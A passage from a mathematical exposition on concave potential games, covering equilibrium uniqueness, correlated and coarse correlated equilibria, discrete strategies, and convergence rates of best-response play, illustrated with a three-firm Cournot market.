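If the potential is strictly concave, there is at most one equilibrium, since the potential would be higher at the midpoint between two maxima than at either of them. The three-firm market has a strictly concave potential, so $(3,3,3)$ is its only equilibrium. If the potential is concave but not strictly concave, there may be many equilibria, and they form a convex set. For example, if two neighbours contribute amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and both receive $-(x_1+x_2-1)^2$, every profile with $x_1+x_2=1$ is an equilibrium.

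*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) uses these facts to study voters who exaggerate. Each player reports a position, the outcome is a weighted combination of the reports, and each player wants the outcome close to their own ideal point. The game has a concave potential, so any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. If two players reported positions in the interior of the permitted set at equilibrium, the potential's gradient with respect to each of their reports would be zero, and the outcome would equal both their ideal points. So when all the ideal points differ, at most one player reports an interior position, and the others exaggerate all the way to the boundary.

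Adding a small, strongly concave penalty to the potential selects a single equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) shows that the new equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the original game. In an exact potential game, ε is at most the smallest penalty at the original maxima. If we subtract $0.1(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ from the potential in the neighbours' game, the smallest penalty is 0.05, where each neighbour contributes 0.5. At the new equilibrium each contributes about 0.476, and either could gain about 0.002 by deviating in the original game.

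### Correlated equilibria

Neyman's theorem is stronger, because it also covers players who coordinate through a mediator. The mediator draws a strategy profile at random from a distribution $\mu$ that everybody knows, and tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if no player can gain on average by disobeying when the others obey. Formally, for every player $i$ and every rule $\xi_i$ that turns a recommendation into some other strategy,

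$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[u_i(x)\big]\ge\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[u_i(\xi_i(x_i),\,x_{-i})\big].$$

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator always recommends the same profile. In a finite game, other correlated equilibria can include profiles that are not equilibria at all. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge:

| | Yield | Push on |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Push on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

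This game has an exact potential, with value 0 if both drivers yield, 1 if only one pushes on and −1 if both do. Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among the three profiles in which at least one driver yields. A driver told to push on knows that the other will yield, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or push on, so obeying gives 4 on average and disobeying gives 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, even though a third of the time they are both told to yield, a profile that is not an equilibrium and does not maximise the potential.

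Neyman proved that if the strategy sets are convex, the payoffs are bounded and the potential is concave with a continuous gradient, then every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of profiles that maximise the potential. If, in addition, the potential is strictly concave and the strategy sets are closed and bounded, there is exactly one correlated equilibrium, in which players always choose the unique profile that maximises the potential.

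The proof, in the form Ui gives it, starts from a maximum $x^*$. Whatever the mediator tells player $i$, she can move a small fraction $t$ of the way from the recommended $x_i$ towards $x_i^*$. If we add up what each player would gain by doing this alone and divide by $t$, then for small $t$ the total is approximately

$$\sum_i\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),\,x_i^*-x_i\rangle\ge\Phi(x^*)-\Phi(x).$$

The right side is never negative, and it is positive whenever $x$ is not a maximum. So if the mediator sometimes recommends a profile that is not a maximum, the average of the left side is positive, and so is at least one player's own average. That player gains by disobeying in this way, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

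Bounded payoffs ensure that one value of $t$ works on average over all recommendations. By concavity, a player's gain divided by $t$ can only grow as $t$ shrinks, and at $t=1$ it cannot be lower than minus the range of her payoffs. (Ui assumes that a maximum exists. Neyman's theorem does not need this, since it shows that a game with a correlated equilibrium must have one.)

In the market, suppose a mediator tosses a coin and recommends either $(2,4,3)$ or $(4,2,3)$. Firm 1 gains by disobeying either recommendation. If it is told to sell 2, it knows that the others will sell 7 units, and selling 2.5, halfway to 3, raises its profit from 6 to 6.25. If it is told to sell 4, it knows that the others will sell 5, and selling 3.5, again halfway to 3, raises its profit from 12 to 12.25.

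### When players must commit in advance

The deviation in Neyman's proof depends on the recommendation, because a player can move part of the way from $x_i$ only if she knows $x_i$. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides whether to obey before hearing her recommendation, and a player who opts out must choose one fixed strategy. In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) use coarse correlated equilibrium to model players who let a platform or cartel act for them, when it cannot punish anyone who opts out.

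The coin toss between $(2,4,3)$ and $(4,2,3)$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the market. Total output is always 9, so the price is always 3 above unit cost and each firm earns 9 on average. If a firm opts out, the others sell 6 units on average, so its best choice is to sell 3 units, which again earns it 9 on average. The market therefore has more than one coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the potential is strictly concave.

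If costs were strictly convex, firms 1 and 2 would save money by always making 3 units instead of switching between 2 and 4, so this coin toss would no longer be a coarse correlated equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg list Cournot markets with linear demand and strictly convex costs among the games with a unique coarse correlated equilibrium. *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) also proves uniqueness for a class of games in which firms sell in several markets.

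In other games the mediator can make everyone better off. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, found two-player games with quadratic payoffs in which coarse correlated equilibria pay more than the Nash equilibrium. Ordinary correlated equilibria cannot do so in these games, because the potentials are concave. Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2020), in *Equilibrium Design by Coarse Correlation in Quadratic Games*, give an example in which two countries cut pollution by $q_1$ and $q_2$ and country $i$ receives

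$$(q_1+q_2)-2(q_1+q_2)^2-q_i^2.$$

In the Nash equilibrium each country cuts 0.1 and receives 0.11. In the best coarse correlated equilibrium, a coin toss decides which country cuts about 0.122 and which cuts about 0.089. Each then receives 0.1106 on average, and a country that opts out can get exactly the same by always cutting 0.096. The improvement is only half a per cent, but by Neyman's theorem there could be no improvement at all if the countries could reconsider after the toss. The country told to cut 0.122 would then cut only 0.107.

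This room for improvement depends on costs. Dokka and colleagues show that the Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium when $c>b$, where $b$ is the coefficient of the squared total and $c$ is the coefficient of a country's own squared cut. In the example, $b=2$ and $c=1$, so this condition does not hold.

The distinction disappears when there are so many players that each is negligible. For such games, *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (2021) shows that a mediator can produce only mixtures of ordinary equilibria when the potential is convex and players minimise costs. *Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) proves that the basic equivalence also holds for large populations. It defines the potential by its slope along lines between population profiles, so there is no need to add up separate conditions for the players.

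### Uniqueness without a potential

The uniqueness of correlated equilibrium does not depend on having a potential. Ui proves it for closed and bounded strategy sets whenever the payoff slopes satisfy

$$\sum_i\langle\nabla_iu_i(x)-\nabla_iu_i(y),\,x_i-y_i\rangle<0$$

for every two different profiles $x$ and $y$. J. B. Rosen had shown in 1965 that this condition guarantees a unique Nash equilibrium. In a potential game, it holds exactly when the potential is strictly concave.

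Suppose two firms sell different goods, and each firm's price falls by 1 for every unit it sells. Firm 1's price also falls by 0.5 for every unit firm 2 sells, while firm 2's price rises by 0.5 for every unit firm 1 sells. The cross-derivatives are −0.5 and 0.5, so if the game has an equilibrium with both outputs in the interior, it has no potential of any kind by Ewerhart's sign condition. The cross effects cancel in the sum above, though, leaving −2 times the squared distance between the profiles, so the game has exactly one correlated equilibrium.

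### Kinks

Without differentiability the equivalence can fail even if the potential is strictly concave. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues give an example in which two players choose numbers between −100 and 100 and both receive

$$\Phi(x_1,x_2)=5-|x_1+x_2|-0.1(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

The maximum is 5, at $(0,0)$. At $(4,-4)$ the potential is only 5 − 0 − 3.2 = 1.8, yet neither player can raise it. If player 1 moves from 4 to $4+d$, the potential changes by

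$$-|d|-0.8d-0.1d^2,$$

which is negative for every $d$ other than zero. By symmetry, player 2 cannot gain either. The same calculation shows that $(t,-t)$ is an equilibrium for every $t$ from −5 to 5, and at the two ends the potential is 0.

The graph has a sharp ridge along the line $x_1+x_2=0$, and a player who moves alone leaves it. At $(4,-4)$ the potential falls at a rate of 0.2 when either player moves towards zero. When both do so together, they stay on the ridge and the potential rises at a rate of 1.6, even though the two separate slopes add up to a fall of 0.4. Play can stop at this point even when players choose best responses. If player 1 starts at 4, player 2's best response is −4, and neither player then gains by moving alone.

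A kink in a player's own cost does no harm. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove the equivalence when $\Phi(x)=J(x)+\sum_iG_i(x_i)$ is concave, the shared part $J$ is differentiable, and each $G_i$ is concave but may have kinks. They need this because they study people who feel losses more strongly than gains, which puts a kink in the payoff where one turns into the other. Since $G_i$ is concave, the fact that player $i$ cannot gain by a small step towards $y_i$ implies

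$$\langle\nabla_iJ(x),\,y_i-x_i\rangle+G_i(y_i)-G_i(x_i)\le0.$$

Adding these up and applying the tangent inequality to $J$ completes the proof as before. (They assume that $J$ and every $G_i$ are each concave.)

For example, suppose each firm in the market pays an extra 5 for every unit beyond the second, perhaps for overtime. At $(2,2,2)$, a firm that sold slightly more would earn 4 per extra unit before paying the extra 5, so it would lose 1 per unit overall. If it sold slightly less, it would lose 4 per unit. So $(2,2,2)$ is an equilibrium, and it maximises the new potential even though the potential has a kink there in each of the three firms' outputs.

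### Concavity in each player's strategy is not enough

A potential can be concave in each player's own strategy but not in all the strategies together. Let two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, with $\Phi=x_1x_2$. At $(0,0)$ neither player can raise the potential alone, because it stays at zero unless both move. The maximum is 1, at $(1,1)$. Only the last step of the proof fails at $(0,0)$. The tangent plane there is horizontal, but the potential rises above it along the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, where it equals $x_1^2$.

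The example still works if the players are not indifferent at $(0,0)$. With $\Phi=x_1x_2-0.1(x_1+x_2)$, a player who moves alone from $(0,0)$ strictly loses, but the potential rises from 0 to 0.8 if both players move to 1. Products like $x_1x_2$ typically appear when players choose probabilities in a finite game, and *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) points out that the potential is then smooth but not necessarily concave.

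### Strategies in whole units

The proof also needs small moves, so it fails if strategies come in whole units. Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, uses the strictly concave potential

$$\Phi(x_1,x_2)=-x_1^2-x_2^2+x_1x_2+\frac{x_1}{3}+\frac{x_2}{2}.$$

If the players may choose any numbers between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is the maximum at $(7/18,\,4/9)$. If they may choose only 0 or 1, the values are:

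| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$x_1=0$** | 0 | −1/2 |
| **$x_1=1$** | −2/3 | −1/6 |

Now $(0,0)$ maximises the potential, but $(1,1)$ is also an equilibrium, because a switch by either player lowers the potential from −1/6 to −1/2 or −2/3. With divisible strategies, player 1 would gain by playing slightly less than 1, but here her only alternative is 0.

The three-firm market has the same problem when firms must produce whole units. At $(2,4,3)$, firm 1 earns 6 and firm 2 earns 12, and each would earn the same by producing three units. Neither can earn more, and firm 3 is at its best response, so this is an equilibrium, as are the five other ways of assigning 2, 3 and 4 units to the firms. The potential is 53 at these six equilibria and 54 at $(3,3,3)$.

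Ui's substitute for concavity is the larger midpoint property. The distance between two profiles of whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, is $\sum_i|x_i-y_i|$. For any two profiles at distance 2, the midpoints are the profiles at distance 1 from both. If $\Phi$ has different values at the two profiles, its highest value among the midpoints must be greater than the smaller of those values. If the two values are equal, the highest midpoint value must be at least as large.

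If $\Phi$ has this property, every equilibrium maximises it. Start at an equilibrium $x$ and move to any other profile $y$ in unit steps, always going to the profile with the highest $\Phi$ among those one step closer to $y$. The first step is a unilateral deviation from an equilibrium, so it does not raise $\Phi$. Suppose a later step raises $\Phi$ but the step before it does not. Then $\Phi$ at the profile between these two steps is no higher than at the profile before it and lower than at the profile after it. No other midpoint has a higher $\Phi$, because each step goes to the highest profile available, so this violates the property. Hence $\Phi$ never rises on the way to $y$, and $\Phi(y)\le\Phi(x)$.

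In Ui's example, the midpoints between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have values −1/2 and −2/3, both lower than the value at either end. In the market, the midpoints between $(2,4,3)$ and $(3,3,3)$ are $(2,3,3)$ and $(3,4,3)$. Both have a potential of 53, which is not greater than the smaller of the two end values, so the property narrowly fails.

A sum of concave functions, each depending on one player's strategy, always has the property. Other kinds of discrete concavity used in optimisation do not imply it, and Ui's two-by-two example satisfies one of them. The result needs only a function that each player's best responses maximise, a weaker requirement than an ordinal potential. Ui left open whether a version of Neyman's theorem on correlated equilibria holds in the discrete case.

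### How far an approximate equilibrium can fall short

In practice players often stop at an ε-equilibrium, so we need to know how far the potential can then be from its maximum. Write $h(x)$ for the shortfall, the maximum of $\Phi$ minus $\Phi(x)$. If $\Phi$ is concave and differentiable and has a maximum at $x^*$, then

$$h(x)\le\sum_i\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),\,x_i^*-x_i\rangle\le\sum_ig_i(x).$$

The first inequality is the tangent bound, which Ui also uses in the proof about correlated equilibria. The second holds because the linear gap $g_i$ is the largest value of player $i$'s term over all targets. At an equilibrium all the gaps are zero, so the equivalence follows again.

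Each player can calculate her own gap from her own payoff, so the players can bound the shortfall without knowing the potential or where its maximum is. When the firms ignored gains of 1 or less, they stopped at $(3.75,\,3,\,2.625)$, where the slopes of their profits are −1.125, −0.375 and 0. The first two slopes are negative, so the best linear target for those firms is zero output, and the three gaps are about 4.22, 1.13 and 0. The shortfall is therefore at most 5.34. The actual shortfall is 0.42, so the bound is loose.

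If we know only that $x$ is an ε-equilibrium, we can use the earlier comparison between a player's gap and her best gain, which requires smoothness. It gives

$$h(x)\le\sum_i\max\big\{2\varepsilon,\;D_i\sqrt{2L_i\varepsilon}\big\}.$$

With a weighted potential, $\varepsilon/w_i$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in player $i$'s term. At the same profile in the market, no firm can gain more than about 0.32. With outputs limited to 12 units, this bound is about 40, nearly eight times the bound from the gaps. It is better to use the players' slopes whenever they are available.

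The bound in the other direction has no square root. No player can raise $\Phi$ by more than the shortfall $h(x)$, so in an exact potential game $x$ is always an $h(x)$-equilibrium.

The square root cannot be removed in general. Let two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, with

$$\Phi(x_1,x_2)=-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2+0.1(x_1+x_2).$$

This potential is concave and each $L_i$ and $D_i$ is 1. From $(0,0)$, a player who moves alone to $s$ changes the potential by $0.1s-s^2/2$, which reaches its maximum of 0.005 at $s=0.1$. So $(0,0)$ is a 0.005-equilibrium. But the maximum of the potential is 0.2, at $(1,1)$, so the shortfall is 40 times the most that either player can gain by moving alone. The bound gives $2\sqrt{2\times0.005}=0.2$, which is exactly the shortfall.

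If we replace 0.1 with a smaller positive number $a$, the best gain is $a^2/2$ and the shortfall is $2a$. The shortfall is then $4/a$ times the gain, which is 4,000 times when $a=0.001$. This ratio grows without limit as $a$ shrinks, so no fixed multiple of ε can bound the shortfall. To guarantee a shortfall ten times smaller in this family of games, the players must respond to gains a hundred times smaller.

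The players lose so much at $(0,0)$ because each holds the other back. If they ignore gains of 0.005 or less, neither makes the first move. But once player 1 moves to 0.1, player 2 can gain 0.02 by moving to 0.2, and player 1 can then gain 0.02 by moving to 0.3. Eleven alternating best responses take them from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the first of these moves brings the smallest gain.

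## How many moves are needed when the potential is smooth and concave

Whenever a concave potential is below its maximum, some player has a positive linear gap, and any player with a positive gap can raise the potential by at least a certain amount. These two facts bound the number of moves needed to come within a given distance of the maximum.

### The 1/t rate

Suppose a game has a concave exact potential and bounded strategy sets, and let $M = \max_i L_iD_i^2$. At each step, the player who can gain the most makes her best response, which we call a greedy move.

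The shortfall $h$ is at most the sum of the gaps, so at least one of the $n$ players has a gap of $h/n$ or more. Her best response would gain at least the smaller of $g_i/2$ and $g_i^2/(2L_iD_i^2)$, and the greedy mover gains at least as much. Each greedy move therefore lowers the shortfall by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{h}{2n},\;\frac{h^2}{2n^2M}\right\}.$$

(The bound also holds if the mover is the player with the largest guaranteed gain, which may be easier to find.)

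Once $h\le nM$, the second term is the smaller one. If $h_t$ is the shortfall after $t$ moves, its reciprocal then grows by at least a fixed amount with every move:

$$\frac1{h_{t+1}}-\frac1{h_t}=\frac{h_t-h_{t+1}}{h_t\,h_{t+1}}\ge\frac{h_t-h_{t+1}}{h_t^2}\ge\frac1{2n^2M}.$$

Adding up $t$ of these inequalities gives

$$h_t\le\frac{2n^2M}{t+2n^2M/h_0}\le\frac{2n^2M}{t}.$$

In the three-firm market, no best response exceeds 6 units, so we can limit outputs to between 0 and 6. Then $M=2\times36=72$ and $2n^2M=1{,}296$. Starting from zero output, where the shortfall is 54, the bound is $1{,}296/(t+24)$, which takes 129,576 moves to fall to 0.01. With a limit of 12 units, $M$ would be four times as large, so it helps to choose the smallest strategy sets that contain every output played.

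If the shortfall starts above $nM$, there is a faster first phase in which each move removes at least a fraction $1/(2n)$ of it. The shortfall can start this high when payoffs are steep but curve only slightly. Suppose the price falls by only 0.01 per unit sold and each of the three firms can make at most 10 units. Then $M=2$ and $nM=6$, while the shortfall at zero output is 354. Each move removes at least a sixth of the shortfall, so the first phase lasts at most 23 moves. In fact, three moves reach the maximum, because each firm goes straight to its capacity.

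When strategy sets are unbounded, distances to the maximum take the place of diameters. Nesterov (2010), in *Efficiency of coordinate descent methods on huge-scale optimization problems*, gives the bound

$$h_t\le\frac{2nL_{\max}R^2}{t+4}$$

for greedy moves, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest $L_i$ and $R$ is a distance to the maximum. It contains $n$ instead of $n^2$, but $R^2$ adds up the squared distances of all the players and so usually grows with $n$ as well. The paper introduces $R$ as a bound on the distance from the starting profile only. The proof also uses it at later profiles, and a greedy move can increase the distance, so $R$ should cover every profile that play may visit.

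### When a random player moves

Finding the player with the most to gain requires information about everyone. Suppose instead that each mover is drawn at random, with equal probabilities. If player $i$ moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to her best linear target, she gains at least $\gamma g_i-\gamma^2C_i/2$, where $C_i\le L_iD_i^2$ is her curvature constant. Let $C$ be the sum of the $C_i$. Since the gaps add up to at least $h$, the average gain over the $n$ possible movers is at least

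$$\frac1n\Big(\gamma h-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}C\Big).$$

If $h\le C$, choosing $\gamma=h/C$ makes this $h^2/(2nC)$, and best responses do at least as well. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall after $t$ moves is at most

$$\frac{2n}{t+2n}\,(C+h_0).$$

The theorem covers players who use the fixed fractions $2n/(t+2n)$ and players who choose the best fraction each time. The initial shortfall matters less in the second case, because after about $n\ln(2h_0/C)$ moves, if that number is positive, the bound continues as if play had started with a shortfall of $C$.

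If all players have the same curvature, $C=nM$ and the leading term is $2n^2M/t$, as for greedy moves. If one player has curvature 100 and 99 others have curvature 1, $C$ is 199 while $nM$ is 10,000, so the bound for random movers is about 50 times smaller than the greedy bound. We can also replace $nM$ with the sum of the $L_iD_i^2$ in the greedy bound, because the player with the most to gain gains at least as much as the average player. The difference between the original bounds therefore doesn't mean that random movers do better.

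Even when the expected shortfall is small, some runs can end with a large one. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the shortfall exceeds ten times its expected value is at most a tenth, but using this inequality to reach a small failure probability $\rho$ multiplies the number of moves by $1/\rho$. *Iteration Complexity of Randomized Block-Coordinate Descent Methods for Minimizing a Composite Function* (Richtárik and Takáč, 2011) shows that far fewer moves are enough. A number proportional to $(n/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\rho)$ brings the shortfall down to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\rho$. *On the Complexity Analysis of Randomized Block-Coordinate Descent Methods* (Lu and Xiao, 2013) later reduced this number further. Both results are for projected steps.

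### Strong concavity

If the potential is strongly concave with constant $\mu$, each greedy move removes at least a fixed fraction of the shortfall:

$$h_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{nL_{\max}}\Big)h_t.$$

To prove this, let $m_i$ be the most that the central inequality guarantees player $i$, which is the largest value of $\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),d_i\rangle-\tfrac{L_i}{2}\|d_i\|^2$ over the moves $d_i$ open to her. One such move takes her a fraction $\mu/L_{\max}$ of the way to her strategy at the maximum $x^*$. Using this move for every player gives

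$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_im_i&\ge\frac{\mu}{L_{\max}}\Big[\langle\nabla\Phi(x),x^*-x\rangle-\frac{\mu}{2}\|x^*-x\|^2\Big]\\
&\ge\frac{\mu}{L_{\max}}\,h(x),
\end{aligned}$$

where the last step is the definition of strong concavity. The largest $m_i$ is at least the average, which is at least $\mu h/(nL_{\max})$. A random mover's expected gain is also at least this average, so the expected shortfall shrinks by the same factor.

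*Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection* (Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) discusses this rate for both kinds of mover. When no constraint binds and all the $L_i$ are equal, the player with the largest guaranteed gain is the one with the steepest slope. When constraints bind, these can be different players, because the one with the steepest slope may have almost no room to move. Nutini and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the rate can then fail if the player chosen to move is the one with the steepest slope or the longest step.

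To reduce the shortfall from $h_0$ to a target $\delta$, it is enough to make

$$\frac{nL_{\max}}{\mu}\ln\frac{h_0}{\delta}$$

moves, rounded up. Each further decimal place of accuracy now costs the same number of moves, whereas under the 1/t bound it multiplies the number by ten.

The ratio $\mu/(nL_{\max})$ reflects how strongly the players' choices interact. It is at most $1/n$, because $\mu$ can't exceed any $L_i$. Suppose the three firms sell different goods, and each firm's price falls by 1 for every unit it sells and by $c$ for every unit another firm sells. Then every $L_i$ is 2. If $c=0$, the firms don't affect each other, $\mu=2$ and the ratio is 1/3. In the original market $c=1$, so $\mu=1$ and the ratio is 1/6. If the goods are complements and each unit sold raises the other firms' prices by 0.9, then $\mu=0.2$ and the ratio is 1/30. There, a joint expansion is worth much more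 than the firms' separate expansions, so they approach the maximum in small steps.

The ratio can also be small just because of the units in which strategies are measured. If $\Phi=-x_1^2/2-50x_2^2$, the players do not interact, and they reach the maximum after one best response each. But $\mu=1$ and $L_{\max}=100$, so the ratio is 1/200. Choosing units that make each $L_i=1$ fixes this, and Nesterov does so by weighting each player's squared distance by $L_i$. If $\sigma$ is the strong concavity constant for this weighted distance, the factor becomes $1-\sigma/n$, with $\sigma=1$ in the example and $\sigma=1/2$ in the original market.

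### Six moves in the market

In the market, the guaranteed factor is 5/6 per greedy move. The table shows what happens if the firms instead take turns choosing best responses, starting from zero output.

| Move | New output | Potential | Shortfall | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1: 6 | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| 2 | Firm 2: 3 | 45 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | Firm 3: 1.5 | 47.25 | 6.75 | 25% |
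| 4 | Firm 1: 3.75 | 52.31 | 1.69 | 75% |
| 5 | Firm 2: 3.375 | 52.45 | 1.55 | 8% |
| 6 | Firm 3: 2.4375 | 53.33 | 0.67 | 57% |

Greedy moves would guarantee a shortfall of at most $54\times(5/6)^6$, or about 18, after six moves. The actual shortfall is 0.67. However, the fifth move removes only one-twelfth of the shortfall, less than the one-sixth guaranteed for a greedy move. It isn't greedy because firm 2 gains 0.14 when firm 3 could have gained 1.27. According to *Worst-case Complexity of Cyclic Coordinate Descent* (2016), a fixed order can be slower than a random one by a factor that grows like $n^2$ in the worst case.

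The first four moves are also greedy if we break ties in the firms' order. If we continue with the greedy rule, firm 3 moves fifth and reduces the shortfall to 0.42, and firm 1 moves sixth and reduces it to 0.11.

The guarantee is so much weaker partly because it is based on the potential's smallest curvature, $\mu=1$, which occurs in directions where one firm's increase offsets another's cut. From zero output, all three firms need to expand together, and the curvature in that direction is 4.

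It also assumes that all players may have equally much to gain. After a best response, the last mover has nothing to gain. Nutini and colleagues point out that a greedy rule therefore never picks the same player twice in a row. In the proof above, the last mover's $m_i$ is zero, so the sum contains at most $n-1$ positive terms. After the first move, the factor improves to

$$1-\frac{\mu}{(n-1)L_{\max}},$$

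which is 3/4 in the market. The third move achieves exactly this. At $(6,3,0)$, firm 1 should cut its output by 3 and firm 3 should expand by 3, which is one of the flattest directions, and both firms have 2.25 to gain.

Nutini and colleagues improve the greedy rate in another way, by measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the players' strategies. With this distance, the strong concavity constant $\mu_1$ lies between $\mu/n$ and $\mu$, and the factor for greedy moves is $1-\mu_1/L_{\max}$, so greedy moves can be up to $n$ times as fast as the random bound suggests. In the market, $\mu_1=4/11$, so the factor improves only slightly, from 5/6 to 9/11.

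From the fourth move on, each greedy move removes exactly three quarters of the shortfall. Firm 2 already produces 3 units, so firms 1 and 3 take turns as if in a two-player game. *On the rate of convergence of alternating minimization* (Both, 2019) proves a bound for alternating best responses that explains the three quarters. If firm 1 changes its output by $d$ from the equilibrium and firm 3 stays put, the potential falls by $d^2$. If firm 3 adjusts to keep the fall as small as possible, the potential falls by $\tfrac34d^2$. When distance is measured using the potential's own curvature, the theorem guarantees that each best response removes at least 3/4 of the shortfall, which is the ratio of the second fall to the first. With ordinary distances it guarantees only half.

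### When one payoff curves sharply

Because the bounds contain the largest $L_i$ or the sum of all of them, a single player with a sharply curved payoff can make them large. With two players, this need not happen. Beck and Tetruashvili (2013), in *On the Convergence of Block Coordinate Descent Type Methods*, show that if two unconstrained players alternate best responses, the shortfall after $t\ge2$ rounds is at most

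$$\frac{2\min\{L_1,L_2\}R^2}{t-1}.$$

If $L_1=1$ and $L_2=1{,}000{,}000$, the bound on the number of moves depends only on $L_1$. Player 2 makes every second move, and right after her best response her slope is zero, so player 1's slope alone bounds how far the potential is below its maximum.

*Alternating Randomized Block Coordinate Descent* (Diakonikolas and Orecchia, 2018) extends this to any number of players. One player, whose $L_i$ may be arbitrarily large, makes a best response after every move by a randomly chosen other player. That player's $L_i$ then does not appear in the bound. With strong concavity, and the other players drawn in proportion to their $L_i$, the bound shrinks by a factor of $1-\mu/\sum L_i$ with each pair of moves, where the sum is over all players except the one who always responds.

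An accelerated method in Nesterov's paper computes the maximum faster, with a guaranteed expected shortfall proportional to $n^2/(t+1)^2$ instead of $1/t$. But between individual players' steps, it combines every player's old and new strategies, and the potential may fall along the way. So although the method calculates an equilibrium, its rate does not apply to players who make improving moves.

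### From a small shortfall to an ε-equilibrium

In an exact potential game, a profile with shortfall $h$ is an $h$-equilibrium, so the 1/t bound guarantees an ε-equilibrium after $2n^2M/\varepsilon$ moves. This is worse than the earlier bound, which needs no concavity and allows at most $h_0/\varepsilon$ moves that gain more than ε. With a weighted potential, player $i$ can gain at most $w_ih$ by deviating from a profile with shortfall $h$.

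Combining the two bounds does better than either. Suppose $h_0\le nM$ and players make greedy moves until nobody can gain more than ε. If play lasts for $s$ moves, the shortfall is then at most $2n^2M/s$. Every later move raises the potential by more than ε, so there are fewer than $2n^2M/(s\varepsilon)$ of them. Choosing $s=n\sqrt{2M/\varepsilon}$ makes the two parts equally long, for a total of about

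$$2n\sqrt{\frac{2M}{\varepsilon}}$$

moves. An ε that is 100 times smaller now requires only ten times as many moves.

For a 0.01-equilibrium in the market, starting from zero output, the arguments give these numbers:

| Argument | Moves |
|---|---|
| 1/t bound on the shortfall | 129,576 |
| Every move gains more than 0.01 | 5,400 |
| Both combined | 720 |
| Factor 5/6 per move | 48 |
| Factor 3/4 after the first move | 31 |
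| Actual greedy play | 8 |

The geometric bounds guarantee that the shortfall is at most 0.01, while the second and third rows guarantee only that no single player can gain more than 0.01, so the shortfall may be larger.

Players can also stop once the sum of their gaps is small enough. When the mover is chosen at random, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show that the expected sum of gaps is at most $6n(C+h_0)/(K+1)$ for at least one of the first $K+1$ profiles. The players have to add up their gaps from time to time to notice when they reach such a profile.

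### Reading the constants off a game

If player $i$ chooses a single number, $L_i$ is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of her payoff with respect to her own strategy, over all the profiles that play may visit. If she chooses several numbers, $L_i$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives in her own variables, over the same profiles. With a weighted potential, we first divide her payoff by $w_i$.

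The diameter $D_i$ is the width of an interval, or the length of the diagonal of a box. For a player who chooses probabilities over a list of options, it is $\sqrt2$. We can usually shrink a strategy set to a convex part that contains the starting point and all best responses, as we did with the limit of 6 units. The reduced game must still contain the maximum of the potential.

To find $\mu$, we write the second derivatives of the potential in a matrix. When each player chooses one number, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2u_i/\partial x_i\partial x_j$, so we can compute it from the payoffs without knowing $\Phi$. We then negate the matrix and take its smallest eigenvalue over all profiles. In the market, the negated matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 4, so $\mu=1$.

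We can also bound $\mu$ from below without computing eigenvalues. We reverse the signs of the entries in the potential's Hessian, subtract from each diagonal entry the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and take the smallest result. With two firms this gives 2 − 1 = 1, which equals $\mu$. With three it gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which proves that the potential is concave but gives no geometric rate.

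For $n\ge2$ firms with a demand intercept that exceeds unit cost by $A$ and a demand slope of $b$, these rules give

$$L_i=2b,\qquad D_i=\frac{A}{2b},\qquad\mu=b,\qquad\frac{\mu}{nL_{\max}}=\frac1{2n}.$$

With 100 firms, each greedy move is guaranteed to remove at least 0.5% of the remaining shortfall, so 100 moves remove at least 39% of the initial shortfall. The number of moves needed for a given relative accuracy thus grows in proportion to the number of firms.

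Players who make best responses do not need these constants. Players who take gradient steps need $L_i$ to choose a step length, but they can estimate it as they go. In Nesterov's procedure for single-number strategies without constraints, a player starts with a low estimate and tries the corresponding step. If the slope changes sign, the step was too long, so she doubles the estimate and tries again from the same point. After an accepted step she halves the estimate, in case it was too high. On average this takes about two slope calculations per move, plus a few at the beginning to correct the first guesses.

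## The order of moves and simultaneous moves

The rates for greedy and random movers do not cover two common cases. Players may move in a fixed order, as the firms did in the six-move table, or all at once.

### Fixed, random and reshuffled orders

After the first move, best responses in the market follow a simple rule. If firm $i$ has just made its best response, the slope of its profit, $12-q_i-Q$, is zero, so $12-Q=q_i$. If firm $j$ moves next, its best response is half of what remains when we subtract the others' output from 12:

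$$\tfrac12\big(12-(Q-q_j)\big)=\tfrac12(q_i+q_j).$$

So firm $j$ moves to the midpoint between its own output and the output firm $i$ has just chosen. In the six-move table, firm 2 went from 0 to 3 because firm 1 had just chosen 6, and firm 3 then went from 0 to 1.5.

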